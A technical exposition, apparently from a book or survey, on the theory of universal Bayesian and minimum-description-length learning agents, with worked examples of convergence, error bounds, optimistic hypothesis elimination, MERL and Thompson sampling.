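The bound applies to agents almost unchanged. For any fixed policy $\pi$, which may depend on the history in any way, the action probabilities cancel in the ratio of $\mu$ to $\xi$, as they do in the update rule. The total expected divergence is therefore again at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, and the mixture's predictions for the future under $\pi$ merge with the true ones.

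With rewards scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, the values of a policy in two environments differ by at most the total variation distance between the futures they predict. Leike concludes that

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability one when $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. This holds for every policy and every $\mu$ in the class. The agent thus learns how much reward its own behaviour will bring. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove the matching result for a single rival environment. Either its likelihood ratio to the truth goes to zero, or it gives the agent's policy the same value as the truth does in the limit.

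However, the result is on-policy, so it covers only the percepts that follow from the actions the agent actually takes. Suppose a machine has two levers, and the agent is sure that the left one pays out with probability 1/2. The right one pays out with probability 0.1 in environment E and 0.9 in environment F. The agent gives E a weight of 0.6 and F a weight of 0.4, so it expects the right lever to pay out with probability $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.9=0.42$. An agent that looks only one step ahead pulls the left lever, learns nothing about the right one and makes the same choice forever. If F is true, its prediction for the right lever stays 0.48 too low.

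This example is consistent with the theorem. The agent predicts the left lever correctly from the first step, and it correctly expects its policy to earn 1/2 per step on average. But it never finds out that it could have earned 0.9. An agent that planned far enough ahead would try the right lever here, though with some priors even a far-sighted agent would not explore.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

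Convergence with probability one allows exceptions. For a fair coin, each infinite sequence has probability zero, so the theorem could fail on any particular one. Some exceptions are harmless. If a fair coin came up heads forever, it would be sensible for a predictor to come to expect heads. The more interesting question is whether the predictions converge on every sequence that looks as if it came from $\mu$.

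The usual way to make this precise is Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that $M(x_{1:n}) \leq c\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for all $n$, where $M$ is a universal prior. Even the universal prior therefore does better than $\mu$ on the sequence by at most a constant factor. Such sequences pass every computable statistical test, and the set of them has $\mu$-probability one.

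A standard textbook contained a proof that the universal prior converges on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik showed that the proof was wrong and that the result does not hold for every universal prior. They built a random sequence for the fair coin, roughly the first one in alphabetical order, along with a specially designed semimeasure. Either a given universal prior fails to converge on this sequence, or mixing it half and half with the semimeasure produces another universal prior that fails to converge on it.

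That left open whether a better universal prior could avoid the problem. According to Leike, Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2013 that none can. Hutter and Muchnik found a lower semicomputable mixture over a smaller class that converges on every random sequence, but it isn't universal.

The exceptional sequences make no practical difference to an agent, because its chance of encountering one is zero. They matter more to the theory, because the universal prior that defines which sequences are random fails to predict some of them.

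### Does the choice of machine wash out?

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, which critics say makes its predictions arbitrary. The usual reply is that enough data removes this dependence. If the true environment is computable, the predictions of every universal prior converge to the true ones and therefore to each other. Switching machines changes the complexity of the true environment by at most a constant $c$ bits, which adds at most $c\ln 2$ nats to the bound on total error.

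The reply is correct, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. To see how this affects short data, we can build a new machine $V$ from an ordinary universal machine $U$. If a program for $V$ starts with 100 ones, $V$ runs the rest of the program on $U$. If it starts with $j$ ones and then a zero, for any $j$ from 0 to 99, $V$ prints $10(j+1)$ zeros followed by ones forever.

$V$ is universal because it can imitate $U$. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. After ten zeros, the program that switches to ones at that point has weight 1/2, slightly more than all the other remaining programs combined, so an agent that uses $V$ predicts a one. The next zero rules out that program, but after twenty zeros the same thing happens with the next program in the list, and so on. The agent makes 100 errors in the first 1,001 symbols, on a sequence that almost anyone would have predicted correctly from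 the start. With a longer list, the errors would continue for as long as one likes.

So for any fixed amount of data, one can get almost any predictions by choosing a suitable universal machine. Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, and suggests first giving the agent all existing scientific knowledge as one long string, then having it predict how the string continues. This helps with machines for which an ordinary programming language takes only a few thousand bits to describe, since that string would be far longer. It does not help against a version of $V$ whose list is longer than the string. To exclude such machines, one has to call them unnatural, and there is no definition of "natural" that all sides accept.

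The reply also depends on the truth being computable. Without that assumption, the predictions of two universal machines may disagree forever, as they do on a sequence Sterkenburg constructed.

This convergence does not extend to the computable approximations that a real program would have to use. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it, finds the bit to which it assigns the higher probability, and prints the other one. The predictor is then wrong at every step of a computable sequence. A second predictor that happens to include this program among its hypotheses would soon get every bit right, so their predictions would never converge, however much data they received. Convergence is guaranteed only for an ideal agent with unlimited data. An agent with little data still depends on a good choice of machine, much as any Bayesian depends on a good prior.

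## Keeping only the simplest hypothesis

An agent can predict and plan with only the simplest hypothesis that fits its history well enough, instead of averaging over all the hypotheses that the history leaves open. It replaces this hypothesis when a better one emerges. Planning this way takes much less computation, and the predictions still become accurate with enough data, but the guarantee on total error is exponentially weaker.

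### Choosing one hypothesis

If every hypothesis is a deterministic program, the obvious one to keep is the shortest program consistent with the history. The agent uses it until a percept contradicts it, then switches to the shortest program that is still consistent. The length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$ is the monotone complexity of $x$, written $Km(x)$. $Km(x)$ never decreases as $x$ grows.

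With stochastic hypotheses this rule is not enough, because a fair coin is consistent with any sequence of heads and tails. Minimum description length (MDL) therefore adds a penalty for poor fit. It picks the hypothesis $\nu$ that minimises

$$-\log_2 w_\nu - \log_2 \nu(x).$$

The term $-\log_2 w_\nu$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, which is $K(\nu)$ under the usual prior weights. The other term is the number of bits needed to describe the data with a code designed for $\nu$, which gives shorter descriptions to more probable data. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, so MDL selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. For a deterministic program, this second term is zero if the program matches the data and infinite if it does not, so MDL again selects the shortest program that matches.

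Suppose that environments A and B give a reward with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4, and that A takes 5 bits to describe and B takes 8. Under A, every percept takes 1 bit to encode. Under B, a reward takes 0.415 bits and a missing reward takes 2. After eight percepts with six rewards, the totals are 13 bits for A and 14.5 for B, so MDL uses A. After sixteen percepts with twelve rewards, the totals are 21 bits for A and 20.98 for B, so MDL switches to B.

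*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) distinguishes two ways to predict with this rule. Static MDL finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its probabilities for the next symbol. Dynamic MDL finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible continuation. If $\varrho(x)$ is the largest value of $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ over all hypotheses $\nu$ in the class, dynamic MDL gives symbol $a$ the probability $\varrho(xa)/\varrho(x)$.

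Suppose A and B are tied. Static MDL then assigns a reward a probability of 1/2 or 3/4, depending on how it breaks the tie. Dynamic MDL uses B for the probability of a reward, 3/4, and A for the probability of no reward, 1/2. These add up to more than 1, and normalising them gives 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture would assign a reward a probability of 5/8. Static MDL is the usual choice in practice, since it needs only one search per step.

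### The cost of relying on one survivor

An example with 1,024 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses isolates the effect of predicting with only one at a time. The true hypothesis predicts only zeros. False hypothesis $i$, for $i$ from 1 to 1,023, predicts its first 1 at step $i$. A learner discards each hypothesis that the data contradict, but always predicts with the first one remaining in a list that has the false hypotheses in numerical order and the true one last. At step 1 it uses false hypothesis 1, which predicts a 1, but the symbol is a 0. The same error occurs with the next false hypothesis at each step through 1,023, so the learner makes 1,023 errors before it reaches the true hypothesis.

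The mixture discards the same hypotheses at the same moments. At step $t$ there are $1025-t$ survivors, and only one of them predicts a 1. The probability that the mixture puts on wrong symbols therefore adds up to

$$\frac{1}{1024}+\frac{1}{1023}+\cdots+\frac12 \approx 6.5,$$

just under Solomonoff's bound of $\ln 1024 \approx 6.9$. A majority vote would make at most one error, at step 1,023, when the truth and one rival are left and the vote is tied.

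The extra errors here come entirely from the order of the list. If the true hypothesis came first, the learner would never err, but the weights give no reason to put it there. Shuffling the list beforehand would reduce the expected number of errors to the same 6.5, because the first surviving hypothesis would then be equally likely to be any of those left.

Poland and Hutter use the same example with zeros and ones exchanged. Dynamic MDL does not have to break ties, but it still predicts badly. At each of the first 1,023 steps, the best hypothesis that continues with a 0 has the same weight as the best one that continues with a 1. After normalisation both symbols get probability 1/2, however many zeros have come before, and the probability given to wrong symbols adds up to 511.5.

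### Convergence with a weaker bound

Poland and Hutter proved that the predictions of static and dynamic MDL converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The class must be countable and contain the true distribution, whose probabilities must sum to one. The observations need not be independent. The proof also bounds the expected squared errors, summed over all symbols and steps. In the table, $w$ is the prior weight of the true distribution.

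| Predictor | Bound on total squared error | Bound for $w = 1/1024$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | 6.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, normalised | $1/w + \ln(1/w)$ | 1,031 |
| Dynamic MDL, not normalised | $8/w$ | 8,192 |
| Static MDL | $21/w$ | 21,504 |

For a true distribution with a complexity of 100 bits, the mixture's bound is 69, while the bounds for MDL all exceed $10^{30}$.

The $1/w$ in the bound for normalised dynamic MDL comes from normalisation. Since $\varrho(x)$ is at least $w\,\mu(x)$, where $\mu$ is the true distribution, the argument for the mixture also applies to the symbols that actually occur, and they contribute $\ln(1/w)$. If all the hypotheses are proper distributions, the values $\varrho(xa)$ for all continuations of $x$ add up to at least $\varrho(x)$, and usually to more by an amount we call the excess at $x$. The sum of the excesses over all strings is at most 1, because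 the terms for successive lengths cancel. But to get the expected error, one multiplies the excess at $x$ by $\mu(x)/\varrho(x)$, which can be as large as $1/w$. With the 1,024 hypotheses, the unnormalised predictions add up to 2 instead of 1 at each of 1,023 steps. The extra amounts total 1,023, almost exactly $1/w$, so no general proof could improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

Poland and Hutter also derived a guarantee for decisions. For any loss function with values between 0 and 1, the average extra loss per step relative to a forecaster who knows the true distribution goes to zero. The total extra loss again depends on $1/w$, so the guarantee has little practical value for complex environments.

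### Coins that are almost fair

The same exponential bound is sharp even without artificial rivals like those in this example, which behave perfectly until they suddenly fail. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, found this for a class that contains only coins with fixed biases. The true coin is fair, and its rivals land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. If there are $2^N$ coins with equal weights, the expected total squared error of static MDL is at least $(2^N-5)/84$. For $N=20$ that is about 12,500, while the mixture's total, measured the same way, is at most 7.

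Rival number $k$ is off by $2^{-k-1}$, so each use of it adds a squared error of $4^{-k-1}$. It takes on the order of $4^k$ tosses to distinguish this rival from a fair coin, and during that time chance often makes it look like the best hypothesis. The smaller error and the longer time cancel out, so each of the about $2^N$ rivals adds roughly the same amount to the total.

The total error over all time may be huge, but most of it comes very late. After a million tosses, only about the first ten rivals have added much to it. For any class of coins, the expected squared error at toss $n$ is at most about $K/n$, where $K$ is the complexity of the true coin in bits. An error that shrinks like $1/n$ is tolerable in practice. With the 1,024 deterministic hypotheses, by contrast, the predictions stay as bad as guessing for 1,023 steps in a row.

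Giving the true coin twice the weight of the others hardly helps, because the problem is how the false coins are arranged. Poland and Hutter showed that MDL converges fast if every false hypothesis very close to the truth is complex. Specifically, suppose there are constants $a \geq 1$ and $b \geq 0$ such that, for all $k$ above $aK+b$, any other coin within $2^{-k}$ of the true bias has a complexity of at least $(k-b)/a$ bits. Then the total squared error is at most a constant times $aK+b$, which is comparable to the mixture's bound when $a$ and $b$ are small. In the class with $N=20$, some false coins lie within $2^{-1000000}$ of the truth but have a complexity of only 20 bits, so the condition holds only if $a$ or $b$ is enormous.

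Ordinary ways of writing numbers satisfy the condition. If the possible biases are finite binary fractions and each digit takes at least one bit, a coin extremely close to the true one needs a long description. In simulations with a code of this kind, the total squared error stayed below half the complexity of the true coin. Under mild conditions, convergence is also fast if the fractions are transformed by a smooth function such as a polynomial. For a class of $m$ coins with any weights, the total squared error is at most a constant times $m+K$.

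The universal prior is a harder case because some numbers extremely close to 1/2 have short programs. For example, $\tfrac12 + 2^{-k}$ has a short program whenever $k$ has one, even if $k$ is huge. Poland and Hutter could not establish fast convergence for all computable biases. They also built a universal machine that has $N$-bit programs for all the nearly fair coins, and with this machine the total error is again of order $2^N$.

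### The shortest program and noise

*Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) studies prediction when the hypotheses are deterministic programs and only the shortest one counts. Each string $x$ gets the value $m(x) = 2^{-Km(x)}$, and the prediction for symbol $a$ is $m(xa)/m(x)$, as in dynamic MDL.

A predictor that keeps only the simplest hypothesis does very well on the observed sequence. If an $s$-bit program prints the whole sequence, the predictor gives the next symbol a probability below 1 at most $s$ times. Each time this happens, the shortest program for the data has become at least one bit longer, and its length can never exceed $s$. The mixture gives the next symbol a probability below 1 every time, because it always keeps a little probability for other symbols.

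The problem is with the probabilities of symbols that do not occur. They also converge to zero, but Hutter's bound on their sum is $2^s$. To show that the sum can be this large, he built the example of the delayed rivals into a universal machine. It has an $s$-bit program for the sequence of zeros and $s$-bit programs for $2^s-2$ rivals, each of which prints its first 1 at a different step. The remaining $s$-bit string is a prefix that makes the machine imitate an ordinary one. With $s=64$, the predictor gives both 0 and 1 a probability of 1 for more than $10^{19}$ steps. The probabilities that the mixture on the same machine gives to the wrong symbol sum to only about 44. Hutter also proved a bound that grows like $s^3$, but it contains a constant that depends on the machine and can be exponentially large.

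In a noisy environment, the predictions may never converge. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits, so every prediction is 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a smaller power of 1/2. If the true probability of a 1 is always 3/8, the prediction is always off by at least 1/8. Normalising doesn't solve this, because with two symbols the possible values include 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 but nothing between them.

These gaps can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a 1 comes with probability 2/5 at every step, and the agent has three options. The first gives a loss of 1 if the next symbol is a 1, the second gives a loss of 2/3 if it is a 0, and the third always gives a loss of 3/8. The first two each have an expected loss of 2/5, so the third is best. But an agent will choose it only if its probability for a 1 is between 3/8 and 7/16, and the normalised predictor never produces such a value. An agent using this predictor therefore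 has an expected loss about 7% higher than necessary at every step.

MDL with stochastic hypotheses avoids this failure. A computable hypothesis and a coded record of the data can be combined into a single program that prints the data. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* concludes that if the hypotheses are all the computable probability distributions, the shortest two-part description is as long as the shortest program, up to a constant number of bits. For a thousand coin flips, both consist mostly of a record of the flips, which contains no information about the next flip. But MDL keeps the hypothesis separate from this record and predicts with the hypothesis alone, which can assign heads any computable probability.

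### Predicting the whole future

Hutter's 2009 paper on total variation proves that MDL also learns to predict the whole future. If the class is countable and contains the true distribution, then with probability one the total variation distance between the hypothesis MDL selects and the true distribution, both conditioned on the data so far, goes to zero.

MDL can prefer a rival $\nu$ to the truth $\mu$ only while $\nu(x)/\mu(x)$ is at least $w_\mu/w_\nu$. This ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, so the probability that it ever gets that high is at most $w_\nu/w_\mu$. The rivals' weights have a finite sum, so these probabilities do too, and with probability one MDL only ever selects finitely many rivals. By the earlier result for single rivals, each of these either drops out for good or makes predictions that merge with the true ones. The hypothesis MDL selects therefore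 predicts the future almost correctly from some time on, though that time can be arbitrarily late, as with the mixture.

This does not require MDL to settle on one hypothesis. Poland and Hutter constructed two hypotheses whose likelihood ratio keeps crossing the threshold at which MDL changes its choice, so MDL switches between them forever. If every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias, MDL does settle on the true coin. In other classes it can settle on a false hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis outputs only zeros and has weight 1/8, while a rival with weight 7/8 gives a 1 at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$. The rival's likelihood never falls below 0.28, so MDL always selects the rival, though the rival's predictions soon become practically perfect.

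### The MDL agent

An agent can act on a single hypothesis as well as predict with it. The MDL agent, which Aslanides credits to Lattimore and Hutter (2011), selects

$$\hat\nu_t = \arg\min_{\nu}\Big[K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})\Big]$$

before step $t$ and takes the action that would be optimal if $\hat\nu_t$ were the true environment. After the next percept it selects again. In a deterministic class, this means that the agent acts on the simplest consistent environment until a percept contradicts it.

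In a noisy world, waiting for a contradiction fails, because no percept has probability zero. If the simplest hypothesis is that a lever pays out with probability 3/4, the agent would believe it forever, even if the lever really pays out with probability 1/2. (Aslanides reports that the MDL agent failed in a class of stochastic gridworlds.)

The likelihood term in the formula fixes this. The two hypotheses about the lever give the same probabilities as B and A, so the false one loses about 0.21 bits of its lead per pull on average. If it started 20 bits simpler, the agent will typically abandon it after about 96 pulls. But the agent must keep the other hypotheses available, because early luck can put a false one ahead for a while.

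The main argument for such an agent is that planning takes less computation. An agent that plans with a mixture, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, must update its beliefs within every future it simulates, while the MDL agent simulates one fixed environment. If that environment is deterministic, each sequence of actions has only one outcome. With two actions and two possible percepts, planning ten steps ahead then involves 1,024 sequences instead of about a million.

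The agent also has one explicit model, which people can inspect and test, whereas a mixture's prediction may come from thousands of hypotheses that disagree about how the world works. Poland and Hutter point out that much of machine learning already works this way. Training a neural network with a penalty for complexity, and then using only the trained network, is approximately static MDL. Their results on coins suggest that this can work well if the code for hypotheses is sensible.

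Finding the best hypothesis can still be hard, and for the class of all programs, no algorithm can reliably find the shortest one consistent with the history. Unlike an agent with a mixture, the MDL agent also plans as if its current hypothesis were certain, so it never sees a reason to test that hypothesis.

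## Discarding environments that have become too unlikely

In 2012 Sunehag and Hutter proposed an agent that, unlike the MDL agent, permanently discards environments that fit the history too poorly. It acts as if the true environment were the remaining one that offers the most reward, so it tests the most attractive possibilities first. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015), they extended the idea and called such agents optimistic.

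A history may never contradict a noisy environment, even one that predicts badly, so the agent needs a likelihood threshold below which it discards an environment. Sunehag and Hutter compare each environment with the one that currently has the highest likelihood. A fixed minimum would not work, because likelihoods keep shrinking as percepts arrive, even under the true environment. If the true environment is B, which gives a reward with probability 3/4, B's likelihood after 100 percepts is typically around $10^{-24}$.

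### Acting on the most promising survivor

The deterministic version starts with a finite class of environments that includes the true one. The agent works out the best policy for each environment and the value of that policy. It picks the environment whose best policy has the highest value and follows that policy. After each percept, it discards all environments that the history contradicts. If the one it was using is discarded, it picks again from those that remain.

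Sunehag and Hutter measure value by the discounted sum of rewards, without dividing by the remaining discount weight, so values range from 0 to 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

One example from the literature, with the rewards rescaled, is a corridor of six squares. The agent starts at the left end, where it receives a reward of 0.5 per step. The four middle squares give no reward. The right end gives 1 per step in one environment and nothing in the other. Staying at the left end is worth 5. Walking to the right end is worth 6.56 if there is a reward there, so the optimistic agent goes. If there is no reward, the agent discovers this on its fifth step, discards the environment that predicted one and walks back, and the trip is worth only 1.94. A Bayesian agent that gave the two environments equal weight would value the trip at 4.25, the average of 6.56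 and 1.94, and would stay at the left end forever.

The optimistic agent eventually acts optimally in any finite deterministic class. Because the class is finite, the agent stops discarding environments at some step. The environment it uses from then on may be false, but it correctly predicts every reward the agent receives, so the agent gets exactly the predicted value. No other remaining environment has a higher optimal value, and the true environment is among those remaining. The agent therefore gets at least the best value attainable in the true environment.

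This proof assumes that the environment the agent picks keeps the highest achievable future reward for as long as it remains under consideration. Suppose that another remaining environment later had a higher one. Both environments are consistent with all the rewards received in the meantime. So when the agent made its choice, it could already have achieved more in the other environment by taking the same actions up to the later step and then switching to the better policy. The agent would have picked that environment in the first place. The argument relies on geometric discounting, under which the relative importance of two future rewards never changes.

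### How many poor steps there can be

Call a step poor if the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable from that point. With a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards more than 44 steps ahead add up to less than 0.1. If the chosen environment survives the next 44 steps, the agent gets the promised rewards during that time, so it falls short of the best value by at most 0.1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a step can therefore be poor only if a contradiction follows within 44 steps. For $N$ environments and discount factor $\gamma$, the 2012 paper bounds the number of poor steps by

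$$N\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

With 10 environments, this gives a bound of about 460 steps, because the formula rounds the 44 steps up to 46. The 2015 paper lowers the bound to about 414, because the history can contradict only the nine false environments. The corridor has one false environment, so the bound is 46, but the agent takes at most five poor steps.

The bound grows in proportion to $N$, rather than $\log_2 N$ like the error bound for a majority vote, because a disappointing action may contradict only one environment. If exactly one of 1,000 levers pays out and each environment names a different lever, any agent may have to pull 999 wrong ones first.

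Sunehag and Hutter describe more structured classes, whose environments are built from laws that each predict some features of the next percept. Suppose a percept has 20 features, and each is either always on or always off. This gives about a million possible environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature. When an observation refutes a law, the agent can discard every environment that contains that law. At most 20 laws can fail, which reduces the bound on poor steps from about 48 million to about 920.

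All these bounds compare the agent with the best it can do from its current history, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent able to destroy itself could satisfy such a bound by doing so. They suggest first ruling out any action that leads to disaster in some surviving environment, then being optimistic about the remaining actions. This fails if one of two actions leads to permanent bliss and the other to permanent misery, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The method then rules out both actions, and no agent can guarantee a good result.

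### A threshold for noisy environments

In the stochastic version, the agent chooses a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1. After each percept, it discards every environment $\nu$ for which

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\leq\; z\,\max_{\nu'}\,\nu'(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The agent then acts as if it were in the remaining environment with the highest promise. It has to choose an environment again at every step, because new percepts can lower an environment's promise without making it unlikely enough to discard.

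Suppose environments A and B give a reward with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4, and B is true. With $z = 0.01$, the agent discards A once B is 100 times as likely, which takes 6.64 bits of evidence. At the average rate of 0.19 bits per step, that is about 35 steps. But if the first twelve steps all give rewards, the agent already discards A, and if the first seven give none, it discards B, even though B is true.

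The agent discards the true environment only if some rival becomes at least $1/z$ times as likely. By the earlier fair-game argument, the probability that a given rival ever does so is at most $z$. Adding these probabilities over all rivals shows that the agent's risk of ever discarding the true environment is at most $z$ times the number of rivals. With $z = 0.01$ and 10 rivals, the risk is at most 0.1.

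| Threshold $z$ | Average steps to discard A | Upper bound on the risk with 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 35 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 70 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 106 | 0.00001 |

A much lower risk thus costs fairly little extra time, at least when the environments differ as clearly as A and B.

The bound is too pessimistic when rivals resemble each other, because they then tend to mislead the agent on the same histories, but it can be exact. Suppose the true environment shows a random number from 1 to 100 at each step, and rival $i$, for $i$ from 1 to 10, always shows the number $i$. With probability 0.1, the first number is 10 or less. One rival then has likelihood 1, while the truth has 0.01, so the agent discards the truth. With probability 0.99, the next number contradicts the remaining rival and leaves the agent with no hypotheses. A Bayesian agent with equal prior weights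 would also lower the weight of the truth, to about 1%, after the first number, but would raise it back to 100% once the next number contradicted the rival.

### Comparing with the mixture instead

The risk need not grow with the number of rivals if the agent compares each environment with the mixture. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, keep an environment $\nu$ only as long as

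$$\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \;\geq\; \delta\,\frac{w_\mu}{w_\nu},$$

where $x$ is the data so far, $\xi$ the mixture, $\mu$ the true environment and $\delta$ the risk the agent accepts. For the truth itself, the condition is simply that its likelihood is at least $\delta$ times the mixture's. The mixture counts as a single rival, so the probability that the truth ever fails the test is at most $\delta$, even if the class is infinite.

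In the example with random numbers, the mixture gives a first number of 10 or less a probability of about 0.092. The true environment gives it a probability of 0.01, which is 0.109 times as much. This ratio is above $\delta = 0.1$, so the agent keeps the true environment after the first step.

The test uses the prior weight of the true environment, $w_\mu$, which the agent doesn't know. In a finite class, the agent can give all environments the same weight, so the two weights in the formula cancel. In an infinite class, it has to guess. If it guesses $w$, only environments with a prior weight of at least $\delta w$ pass the test before the first percept, and there are at most $1/(\delta w)$ of these. If the guess is far too high, the agent discards the true environment before seeing anything. Lattimore and colleagues suggest guessing low and accepting weaker bounds, or lowering the guess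 over time, but leave the analysis to future work.

### Why the surviving environments are good enough

Sunehag and Hutter proved that if the agent never discards the true environment, the gap between its value and the best attainable value converges to zero with probability one.

The earlier result on merging implies that each false environment either eventually falls below the threshold or makes predictions that merge with the true ones for the actions the agent takes. Since the class is finite, all the remaining environments eventually give the agent's own policy nearly its true value. They may still differ in the results they predict for other actions.

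If the agent kept using the same environment from then on, the proof could finish as in the deterministic case, because the value the agent expects is at least the best value achievable in the true environment, and the agent receives almost what it expects. But the agent may switch environments at every step. The proof therefore constructs an artificial environment that, after each history, behaves like the one the agent is then using. In this artificial environment, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the best value achievable at the start in any of the remaining environments. Because the remaining environments behave almost the same under this policy, its value in the true environment is almost as high.

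The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Its guarantee also has a fixed probability of failing, at most $z$ times the number of rival environments, and more data cannot restore the true environment once the agent has discarded it.

### What discarding adds and what optimism adds

The corridor shows why the agent needs both optimism, which leads it to test predictions of high reward, and discarding, which stops it from acting on predictions that have failed. The Bayesian agent would also give up the false environment after visiting the right end, but it never goes there. An agent that was optimistic but never discarded anything would go there and stay forever, earning nothing and always expecting to earn 1 at the next step.

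*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) describes MERL, an agent that runs deliberate experiments to decide which environments to discard. MERL looks for the policy whose predicted return differs most between two environments it has not yet discarded. If the difference is large enough, MERL follows that policy for a while, compares the actual return with both predictions, and keeps a running total of each environment's errors. It discards an environment when that environment's total is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If no large difference remains, MERL follows the best policy for the first remaining environment in its list.

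Unlike Sunehag and Hutter's agent, MERL has a bound on the number of poor steps it takes in stochastic environments. The bound is proportional to the number of environments, apart from logarithmic factors, and Lattimore and colleagues proved that no agent can do much better in every class. But the constants are so large that with 10 environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound allows more than a trillion experiments, each many steps long.

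Sunehag and Hutter call MERL's way of exploring irrational. If one option is known to return between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3, there is no reason to try the second, but MERL may try it because the second option's return is more uncertain. An optimistic agent would ignore the second option. The 2015 paper combines MERL's test with optimistic choices and proves a similar bound for an agent that cares only about its next reward. The bound is conjectured, but not proved, to hold for agents that look further ahead.

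Optimism can also work if the agent reweights environments instead of discarding them. In another version of the agent, the hypotheses are a few mixtures of environments, for example one for each of several universal machines, and the agent acts on the mixture that predicts the highest achievable reward. If each mixture includes the true environment, its predictions for the agent's own policy converge to the true ones, so no mixture can keep predicting too much reward. The agent becomes optimal if, from some step on, at least one mixture always predicts at least as much achievable reward as the true environment offers. With only one mixture, this agent is AIXI, whose mixture may well predict too little, as in the corridor.

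In *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks an environment at random according to the posterior weights and acts for a while as if it were the true one. This method needs neither thresholds nor optimism. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent's value converges to the optimal value in mean (on average over possible histories). So the guarantee that a plain Bayesian agent lacks comes mainly from exploration, and discarding environments is one rather crude way to make exploration effective.

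Discarding environments this way is crude partly because all the survivors count equally. A simple environment and one that needs a million bits to describe have the same influence if both are above the threshold, and the agent acts on the complex one if its predicted reward is slightly higher. If the class contains a thousand far-fetched environments with high predicted rewards, the agent can end up exploring in vain for each of them. Prior weights would help it identify the more plausible environments, but this agent doesn't use them. The advantage is that it needs no prior, and its guarantee holds for every environment in the class.

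Optimism also conflicts with the betting argument for Bayesian beliefs, in which an agent accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the reverse. An optimistic agent may accept both sides, because each side can look good in a different environment. Sunehag and Hutter defend this by arguing that an agent takes one action at a time, so nobody can sell it both sides at once, and that it may learn the outcome only by accepting. This seems reasonable for an agent that cannot plan its whole life in advance. An agent that could would already account for the value of information, and so would have less need for optimism.

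### Classes with infinitely many environments

If a lever can pay out with any probability between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many environments, but most of them are nearly the same. The class is compact, so for any given distance, some finite set of environments includes one within that distance of every member of the class. Environments can be grouped around the members of this set. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them after any history. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, each group can span payout probabilities up to 0.02 apart, so 50 groups cover one lever. Ten levers need $50^{10}$ groups, or about $10^{17}$. MERL can test groups instead of single environments, judging each group by its best-fitting member and discarding a whole group at once. Its bound grows with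 the number of groups, so the bound soon becomes too large to be useful in practice.

The 2012 paper instead used total variation distance over the whole future, which is less suitable. By this measure, two coins with different biases are as far apart as possible, because the proportion of heads in an endless series of tosses distinguishes them with certainty. The paper also shows why a simple likelihood threshold is not enough for a continuous range of hypotheses. Some false bias will almost always fit the tosses slightly better than the true one, and chance will eventually make the difference large enough to discard the truth. To prevent this, Sunehag and Hutter also keep all environments within a certain radius of the survivors and shrink the radius to zero as data accumulate.

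An optimistic agent might explore forever if it considered every environment in a countably infinite class, such as the class of all computable environments. However many environments it has discarded, there is always another in which the maximum reward comes a little later. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic agent can become and remain optimal in every computable environment, even if all the environments are deterministic.

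Their argument uses a discount factor of 0.9. In one environment, pressing "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives none, so the best value is 5. Pressing "down" three times in a row reduces the value at the start of the run to at most 3.65. An agent that becomes optimal here must therefore stop doing this after some step $T$. A second environment is identical, except that three presses of "down" in a row after step $T$ make every later press of "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never finds this out and gets a value of at most 5, although pressing "down" all the time would be worth at least 7.29. Both environments are computable, because a program for the second one only has to contain the number $T$.

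One response is to start with a finite class and add environments gradually, which in deterministic classes can make the agent optimal at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Another is to explore at random, which lets the agent keep trying long runs of "down" forever, as long as the probability that it will start one soon goes to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. If it plans only a bounded number of steps ahead, its value approaches the optimum with probability one in every computable environment, including stochastic ones.

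## Why accurate beliefs do not ensure good actions

As the example with two levers showed, an agent can correctly predict the results of everything it does and still pass up a much better course of action forever. It has to explore to learn about the actions it avoids, but exploring is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent.

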